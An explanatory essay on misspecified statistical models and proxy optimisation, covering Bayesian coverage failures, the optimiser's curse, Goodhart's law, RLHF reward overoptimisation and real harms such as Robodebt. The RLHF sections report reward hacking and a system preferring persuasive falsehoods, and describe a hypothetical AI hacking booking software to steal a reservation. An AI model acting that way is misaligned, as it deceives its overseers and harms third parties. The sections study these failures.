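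*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) describes the mismatch with two quantities. *H* measures how sharply the fit worsens as a parameter moves away from its best value. *I* measures how much the slope of the fit at that value varies from one set of data to the next. The posterior variance is 1/*H*, while the actual variance of the estimate is *I*/*H*². If the formal model is right, *H* equals *I* and the two variances agree. For one morning of lead readings, *H* is 0.1 and *I* is 0.55, so the posterior variance is 10 and the actual variance is 55.

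Chib, Shin and Simoni (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models*, measured the effect in a simulation. They generated data around a line with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 1, and estimated the slope assuming that the errors average zero at every point along the line. In the misspecified version, they fixed the intercept at 0.5, so that no slope could make the assumption true. The 90 per cent credible sets then had coverage of 86 per cent with 250 data points and 80 per cent with 1,000. With the correct intercept, coverage stayed near 90 per cent at both sample sizes.

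Each figure comes from only 100 repetitions, which leaves a chance error of about 4 percentage points, so the fall from 86 to 80 could be luck. The gap between 80 and the advertised 90 is harder to explain by chance. Chib and colleagues point out that misspecification can push coverage above the advertised level as well as below it.

### When the posterior does not settle

The conditions in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem can fail in a fairly ordinary analysis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) studied a regression, which predicts one quantity from others. The outcome depended on four predictors, each with a weight of 0.1, plus random noise. The analysis considered formulas with 0 to 50 predictors, including the right one. Like most textbook regressions, it also assumed that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The experimenters broke only this assumption, by tossing a coin for each data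 point and setting the outcome and all the predictors to exactly zero if it landed heads.

Adding these easy points made the standard Bayesian analysis worse, even though they lie exactly on the line it should find. It found the right formula and estimated its own accuracy well without them, but once they were included, it gave most of the probability to formulas with far too many predictors, and its errors were larger than it predicted. Grünwald and van Ommen reported in 2014 that its average squared error over roughly the first 100 data points was about three times that of the best formula on the list.

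The analysis eventually recovered, but it needed much more data when the list had 100 predictors instead of 50. Searching through more options has its own risks, but here the longer list did no harm when the noise assumption was true. Several other common methods for choosing a formula also had severe problems with the easy points. One was cross-validation, which tests each formula on data held back from the fitting.

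This happens because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any of them alone. An even mixture of the two coin hypotheses gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is exactly right for a fair coin. In the regression, the complicated formulas give different predictions almost everywhere but nearly the same prediction at zero. Their mixture therefore makes precise predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere, which resembles the real noise better than any single formula can. So the mixture gave the incoming data a higher probability than the best formula did, even though its central prediction and most of its formulas were poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression.

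They admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and their experiments do not prove that the failure would last for ever with an unlimited list of predictors. But a milder form of the failure still appears when the easy points vary slightly instead of being identical. They also cite a preliminary study in which De Heide found the same kind of overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London.

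### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair that makes the data count for less. Before applying Bayes's rule, the analyst raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. For the lead readings, η = 1/5.5, or about 0.18, gives exactly the right variance, because it makes ten readings count as about 1.8.

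Nobody knows the right η in advance, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with a procedure called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and predicts each new point from the points before it. It scores each prediction by the average penalty of single hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior. It never scores the mixture as a whole, so a mixture of poor formulas gains no advantage. In the experiments with easy points, SafeBayes did far better than the ordinary rule, and when the noise assumption was true it did only slightly worse.

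The mathematical guarantees for SafeBayes hold only under restrictive conditions, and its choice of η can depend on the order of the data. Wu and Martin compared it with three other ways of choosing η. All four worked in some of their examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. The most reliable for coverage was a method Martin co-invented, which adjusts η until intervals from resampled data contain their target at the stated rate.

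A single η also widens or narrows every interval by the same factor, so it cannot correct both when one parameter's interval is too narrow and another's is too wide. It cannot add a missing hypothesis either. With η = 0.1, a surplus of 10 heads gives the coin observer modest odds of four to one. But after 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 brings the odds back to a million to one, even though both hypotheses are false.

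### Correcting the variance

Another approach keeps the estimate but replaces the stated variance, 1/*H*, with the real one, *I*/*H*². Frazier and colleagues build this correction into a new posterior, which uses the observed variability of the slope of the fit in place of the usual probability of the data. They show that its credible sets reach their stated coverage in large samples even when the formal model is wrong, and their examples suggest that the new posterior also works in small samples.

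The correction still depends on an assumption about which data are independent. If the water company's analyst estimates *I* from the variation between single readings, the result is 0.1, the same as *H*, and the interval does not change. To get 0.55, the analyst has to compare whole mornings, which means already suspecting that readings from the same morning share an error. If the company had set the instrument once for all 400 mornings, every reading would contain the same error. The readings would then cluster around the wrong level, and comparing them with one another could not reveal the error.

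### Checking predictions against the data

An analyst can also check whether the formal model would plausibly produce the data. The coin observer's favoured hypothesis predicts about 80 heads in 100 tosses, and under it the chance of 55 or fewer is about one in 70 million. This check exposes the error hidden behind the million-to-one odds because it compares the hypothesis with the data instead of with its rival.

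A similar check works on the regression with easy points. If the formal model and prior were right, the mixture of formulas would almost never predict much better than a formula drawn from the prior. In one run, Grünwald and van Ommen found that after about 90 data points the mixture was ahead by a margin that a correct model and prior would produce with a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. They also point out, in the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, that a chosen learning rate η well below 1 means the formal model can't be right as it stands and may need changing.

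A check of this kind can find only the faults it is designed to detect. A chart of all the lead readings would show the bell curve the analyst expected, because each reading taken alone behaves as assumed. The fault appears only in the averages for each morning, which vary more than they would if the readings were independent. When a model fails a check, the analyst still has to work out what is wrong and what to replace it with.

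### The best fit may be the wrong quantity

Even a repaired interval has a limited meaning. Frazier and colleagues call a credible set well calibrated if it contains the best-fitting parameter, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, as often as its stated probability implies. Wu and Martin note that this parameter generally has no real-life interpretation, though in some formal models it gives the correct average of the quantity under study.

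Suppose nine chair repairs out of ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110. If an analyst fits a bell curve to these times, the best fit has a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 30, so it gives about a quarter of repairs a negative duration. With enough data, a well-calibrated interval for the mean still narrows around 20. An owner who pays joiners by the minute needs the mean to work out the wage bill, but a customer who wants to know how long a typical repair takes needs the median, 10 minutes, and a narrower interval around 20 does not help.

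In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend fitting the model directly for its intended purpose in such cases. For example, if the analyst penalises each error by its size instead of its square, the best fit becomes the median. This works for one purpose at a time, or for a few closely related ones. They regard serving several unrelated purposes with a single analysis as an open problem, so the analyst needs to know what the answer is for before choosing how to measure the fit.

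## Why can searching harder make the mismatch worse?

Suppose the owner of the workshop forecasts how much profit a new design would add each week, and the forecasts are right on average. An owner who considers only one design has no reason to expect it to earn less than its forecast. But if the owner forecasts a hundred designs and builds the one with the highest forecast, it will probably earn less than predicted. A design can rank first because it is good or because its forecast is too high, and each extra design adds another chance that the top forecast is a large overestimate.

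### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. In the simplest case, every design is really worth 0, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With *n* designs, the winning score is the largest of *n* random errors, so the owner expects a profit of that size but gets nothing. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one error is below *x*, the probability that all *n* are below *x* is *F*(*x*)ⁿ. That probability is one half when *x* is about 1.5 for 10 designs, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, and the average winning score is close to these figures.

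But designs usually differ in real value, so the last two columns of this table assume that real values also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Designs considered | Winner's average score, if all are worth 0 | Winner's average score, if real values vary | Winner's average real value, if real values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
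| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In both cases, a longer search makes the best-scoring design fall further short of its forecast. But when real values vary, a longer search also finds better designs. The best-scoring design out of 1,000 falls short by 2.29 on average, but is still worth twice as much as the best-scoring design out of 10.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative, whatever shape the errors have, provided that each forecast is right on average. Let *w* be the design with the highest score and *b* the design that is really best. Then

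score(*w*) − value(*w*) ≥ score(*w*) − value(*b*) ≥ score(*b*) − value(*b*).

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *w*, and the second because *w* scores at least as high as *b*. The last quantity averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

The curse weakens when the options are easy to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose real values are equally spaced, and measure both the gaps and the disappointment in standard deviations of the error. With no gap, the average disappointment is 0.85. With gaps of one, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. With gaps of three, it is 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98 per cent of the time. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation. Errors that all the forecasts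 share, such as a wrong price for timber, also reduce the disappointment, because they affect all the options equally.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as weak evidence and combine it with a prior. If real values have an average of *m* and a variance of ω², and the errors have a variance of σ², the best estimate of an option's value is

*m* + [ω² / (ω² + σ²)] × (score − *m*).

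In the table ω² and σ² are equal, so the owner should halve every score. On average, half the winner's score equals its real value. If all the forecasts are equally reliable, this makes the owner's expectations more accurate but doesn't change which design wins. The choice can change when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose real values average 0 with a variance of 4. A familiar design scores 5 with an error variance of 0.25, and an experimental one scores 7 with an error variance of 4. Shrinkage reduces the 5 to 4.7 and the 7 to 3.5, so the familiar design wins.

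The formula assumes that the owner knows how much real values vary and how large the errors are, that both follow bell curves, and that the errors are unrelated to the real values. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these distributions, as do some commenters on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Ben-Haim suggests setting the lowest acceptable result and choosing the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. If the owner needs at least 3, the familiar design is safer, with a margin of four standard errors compared with two for the experimental one. If the owner needs 4.8, the experimental design is safer. This method needs no prior, but the owner still has to know which forecasts are less reliable.

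Shrinkage can work even when its assumptions are substantially violated. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) evaluated a version of it at Meta and found that even then it had less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods.

### When the score leaves something out

Leaving something out of a model can make the winning plan bad, whereas noise only makes it less good than its score suggested. The workshop's original formal model ignored wood, and the solver chose 40 chairs, which uses more wood than any other plan that fills the 40 hours. That plan needs 160 units of wood, while a plan picked at random from those that fill the hours would need about 130 on average. Chairs scored well per hour partly because they use more wood, which the model didn't count. Repeating the calculation would not remove this error, though it might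 average out noise.

People often discuss such cases as examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished the year before. The regressional kind results from noise. In the extremal kind, optimisation reaches unusual cases in which the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. In the causal kind, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as jamming a barometer's needle to stop the rain. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes.

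In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied omission with a mathematical model. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, they can't all be high at once. The person gives an optimiser a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The optimiser then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

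Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the real value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 2 and the others at 6, and that the optimiser wastes nothing.

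| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The real value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16, but the proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would not notice the fall.

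Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This might do little harm if the omitted attributes matter little. Their main theorem gives a condition under which the optimiser will push the real value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level of real value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. In practice, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

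Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Each additional resource moved to revenue adds less value than the last, while diversity keeps falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero for every attribute.

The paper proposes two main remedies. One is to stop the optimiser from changing anything that the proxy omits. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 and the real value would reach 19.5. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it counts the attributes that matter most at the time. If the optimiser wastes nothing, small enough steps are guaranteed to improve the real value until the attributes in the proxy matter no more than the most important one outside it. Combining the two leads to the best possible state if the proxy always covers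 the attributes that matter most and least, and all other attributes stay fixed.

### Does the theorem describe how proxies fail?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons for thinking that the compactness condition is the wrong explanation. The first is that the condition doesn't guarantee harm. If the website had started with diversity and well-being at 4 instead of 6, its real value would have risen from 12 to 14.1, because neither could fall below zero. The theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if an omitted attribute could fall far enough.

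The second objection is that the condition excludes cases where proxies clearly fail. The condition can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But we could squeeze the website's real values into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The optimiser would still take the same path to the same state, which is worse than the start, even though the condition no longer held.

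Neth suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. This guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually does harm. For example, a university department that rewards the number of publications may gain at first from having more papers, even if each is somewhat less significant, but not if the papers become worthless.

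Both objections are correct, and the second is especially strong, because whether a change makes things worse shouldn't depend on the scale used to express value. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about when losses have no limit, which requires a scale without a lower bound. Actual Balance is also stronger than necessary. On the website, the best feasible state with no diversity has a real value of 17.3, better than the starting 16, and the same is true of well-being. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet the proxy still makes things worse, because it drives both attributes to zero at once. It is enough to require that every state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum be worse than the present. This requirement nearly restates the conclusion, but people can judge whether it holds before they adopt a proxy.

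Neth also doubts the remedies, since someone who could measure every attribute and how much it matters would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even the direction can be hard to know if the harm comes late or could have other causes. None of these theorems predicts how soon a proxy will fail.

### Rare but enormous errors

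Noise can also make a search fail without any trade-off between attributes, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the real values of designs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores are accurate except that each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault. A fault adds a bonus unrelated to the design's quality, and the bonuses are so large and varied that the design with the biggest one always wins. With 10 designs, a fault is unlikely, and the winner's real value averages 1.5. With 100, it averages 2.3. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one fault, and the average falls to 1.2. With 10,000, the average is almost 0, no better than choosing at random.

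Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind for a score that is the sum of a real value and an independent error. They consider how the average real value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has sufficiently light tails, meaning that very large errors become rare fast enough, and real values have no upper limit, this average grows without limit. If the error has heavy tails and real values have much lighter ones, it falls back to the average real value of all the options, because an extremely high score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from a high real value.

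This returns the searcher to the starting point but does no further harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that, in the cases they study, the tail of the error determines which effect occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the real value. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when the error and the real value both have light tails. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimisation does harm.

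### What happens when systems optimise a learned proxy

Developers often train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising such a proxy in 2022. To get a true score for every answer, they used a fixed scoring network in place of human judges and trained proxies on its preferences. As they optimised a proxy harder, the true score first rose and then levelled off or fell. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *K* between the optimised system's answers and the original's, and the early rise was roughly proportional to √*K*.

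In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the square root with the same arithmetic as the optimiser's curse. Suppose a system produces *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of optimisation is then *K* = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. They prove that if true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed σ√(2*K*). For σ = 1, the limits are 1.7 and 3.4, slightly above the 1.54 and 3.24 that a perfect judge would achieve.

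The amount of human feedback sets a second limit. In their formal model, *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers, so the gain can't exceed that from choosing the best of them. This limit grows roughly as √(log *M*), which rises by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large scoring network as the judge and three sizes of smaller network as proxies. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) fitted the peak true score well (*R*² = 0.992). A curve in log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment barely distinguishes the two, but a straight line in *M* fitted much worse (0.571). More feedback allows more optimisation before the true score starts to fall, but each further gain requires many times more data.

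Other recent work suggests that this decline is hard to avoid. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring network, deteriorate similarly. Retraining the proxy on new human feedback slows the decline, but the gains shrink with each round. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that no single value of *K* is safe for every system. With one training method, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model deteriorated severely at values of *K* that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller model or a larger one.

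Developers often penalise a large *K* to keep the system close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this offers no guarantee if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. If the original system gives answers with an undeserved score of a million or more once in 10¹² tries, raising that frequency to once in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score while *K* stays below 0.0002. The answers are no better, and the penalty barely increases. When Kwa and colleagues examined two scoring networks, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They warn that future proxies may differ, and that in practice the errors are probably not independent of quality.

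Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose systems need a principled limit on optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove under their assumptions that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, but the proof doesn't specify that amount. Developers can look for the turning point as it happens by asking people to judge new answers, but this works only if those judgements are sound.

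### When the formal model of the person is wrong

A system that learns from human choices needs a formal model of how people choose. The standard one treats people as "noisily rational": they usually pick the better option, and mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. If two answers are worth *R*₁ and *R*₂ to a person, the probability of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/β)),

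where β measures the noise. With β = 1, a person picks an answer that is better by 1 about 73 per cent of the time.

This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 unit more to people than a persuasive but false one, yet 73 per cent of them choose the false one because they can't check the facts. The formula implies that the false answer is worth 1 unit more. Collecting more ratings increases the system's confidence in this wrong conclusion, just as more tosses did for the observer who had not allowed for a fair coin. An optimiser that searches for high scores will then favour persuasiveness over accuracy.

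Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves, so the feedback rewards the hack. Dragan also describes a study of a task whose true reward was known. Training on human feedback raised human evaluators' ratings of the system while its actual performance got worse.

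Aouad and colleagues' experiments can't reveal this problem. In some of them, random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, but the noise followed the standard formula, so the formal model of the judge was still correct. The scaling law held under that noise, but this isn't evidence that it would hold with judges who are fooled in a consistent direction.

*Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knew how the person was irrational could allow for it, and sometimes learned more than they would have from a rational person.

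Noisy rationality is still a better assumption than perfect choice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference based on noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error about how people choose, while inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. But no standard formal model of choice tolerates a mistake about how actions change the world or how much the person discounts the future. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) notes that if noisy rationality can't explain people's behaviour when their goals are known, it can't be used to infer their goals from behaviour either. Its alternative model allows for systematic mistakes, and it predicted people's behaviour better in the paper's experiments.

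Dragan recommends that a system stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on a single estimate. This helps when, for example, people have approved of a little persuasion but the system has no evidence about whether they would accept a lot. Dragan adds that staying uncertain doesn't correct systematically biased feedback.

### When harder search is harmless

Harder search is safe when the objective is exactly what people want. In Go, the rules define a win, so a program that gets better at winning is getting better at the task. An incomplete objective can be equally safe if what it omits doesn't affect the choice. For example, an objective for planning a workshop's output can leave out the wood supply if the workshop has more wood than any plan needs.

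A limit on the size of the errors also helps, because the winner then falls short of the best option by at most twice that limit, however many options the search covers. Without such a limit, searching longer still improves the result on average if the errors are independent of the real values and have light enough tails, as in the first table. It can also help when the errors have heavy tails, if the real values have even heavier ones, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an exceptionally good option than from an exceptionally large error. Maier and colleagues call this case benign.

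The conditions must hold for the options that the search reaches. Checking the scores of ordinary designs shows how large the errors usually are, but a search through a million designs selects ones with unusually large errors. An owner who wants to search further should therefore use the extra checks on the top-scoring designs.

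## What happened when deployed systems used the wrong formal model?

The workshop loses part of a week's profit when its formal model leaves out the wood. Hospitals, government departments and a school district have used formal models with similar faults to make decisions about many thousands of people. In four of these cases, researchers or official investigators traced the harm to a particular mismatch between the model and the real problem.

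### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This care is expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large hospital. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The developers left out race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

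The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. It assumed these were the sickest patients, and the developers used future cost as a proxy for sickness.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Counting diagnoses can mislead because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them, but blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

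The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias between patients and doctors. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will rate people who get too little care as healthier than they are.

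Testing how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed this fault, because it did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The Society of Actuaries also measured how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used ones, including this one. The fault was in the objective of predicting cost, and researchers found it only when they compared the scores with something else.

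They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3 per cent of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The change was a disadvantage if the hospital mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The top group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs when the algorithm predicted cost, and 12.1 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions.

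A separate simulation produced a much larger figure. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the simulation used illnesses that the researchers could see afterwards, so an algorithm that had to predict them might produce a much smaller increase.

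The doctors who made many of the final decisions corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen. The study shows who missed out on extra help, but it did not measure how much sicker they became as a result.

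### Robodebt and the evenly spread year

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. The system then compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as undeclared income.

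Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. They truthfully report no income for those 13 fortnights. The system averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year and gets A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person with no income is entitled to the full A$500, but if the system assumes they earned A$1,000, it calculates an entitlement of only A$50. It then claims a debt of A$450 for each fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing.

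The formal model had the right annual income and average, but no variable for when the person earned the money. This omission does no harm if the person earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging in effect assumed that many people on benefits had stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

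Anyone could have exposed the fault by working through one example like the one above, or by comparing a few calculated incomes with real payslips. Checking the arithmetic or comparing each person's yearly total with tax records would have found nothing wrong. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about the problem in 2017, thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

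*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, describes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. By then, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported.

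The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its witnesses included mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words on the day of its release in his remarks, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Better testing could have prevented the first false debts, but for most of the time the scheme ran, people had already publicly identified the error.

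### Flights that looked like emigration

A British case from 2025 began with a more careful test. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office compared the details with airline data and returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

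The data came mainly from information that airlines send before departure, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so if someone flew out of Northern Ireland, returned through the Republic of Ireland and drove across the land border, the system would show a departure with no return.

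HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, immediately stopping each family's payments, and judged 61 per cent of the families ineligible.

The full scheme, which started in August 2025, differed from the pilot in several ways. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff were not available in time and it thought the check too difficult for temporary staff to do at the start. Claimants who had travelled to most European countries now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered the past five years instead of the past 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change, and did not notice it until after the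 scheme had begun because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and again stopped payments immediately. By mid-October, phone calls from claimants and press reports had made it clear that many claimants had never left. The Detail reports that HMRC wrongly suspended payments to around 13,700 families, and that about 9,600 were found ineligible.

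The National Audit Office estimated that 38 per cent of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. Moving the payroll check stopped payments to people whom the pilot would have left alone, but it does not by itself explain this fall, because both figures include the people whom the check removed.

HMRC thinks the proportion fell because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. If so, either the calls let some ineligible people through, or the pilot had cut off some eligible families who failed to produce the right documents. HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, so the pilot's success rate may partly have measured how well people dealt with the paperwork.

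The formal model had no variables for whether a person had actually travelled or whether they had returned by another route. The payroll check partly compensated for this, so the pilot's results could not show that the scheme would work without it. A small trial of the revised procedure would probably have exposed the problem before it affected thousands of families.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simpler payroll check. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it ran the payroll check first and gave families a month to reply before stopping any payment. It also excluded claimants in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, added sea and rail journeys to the data, and at first opened no more than 50 new cases a week. The travel data had still been useful. HMRC estimates that the enquiries opened in 2025 saved £60 million.

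### School buses in Jefferson County

Jefferson County Public Schools, which includes Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers. In 2021 it hired the company AlphaRoute to choose new school start times and bus routes by computer, so that fewer buses could each serve more schools in turn. The district had been running 770 routes, and AlphaRoute's solution used 567 buses.

The new routes began on August 9, 2023, the first day of school. Of the arrivals with location data that morning, 68 per cent came after the school bell, according to *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned from Prismatic Services. WDRB, a local television station, reported that some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m.

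Part of the mismatch was in how long buses need at each stop and each school. AlphaRoute had asked the district for these times and later wrote shorter ones beside several of the district's answers.

| Time allowed | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| For each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| For each pupil getting on or off | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| At a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
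| Between arrival and the opening bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |

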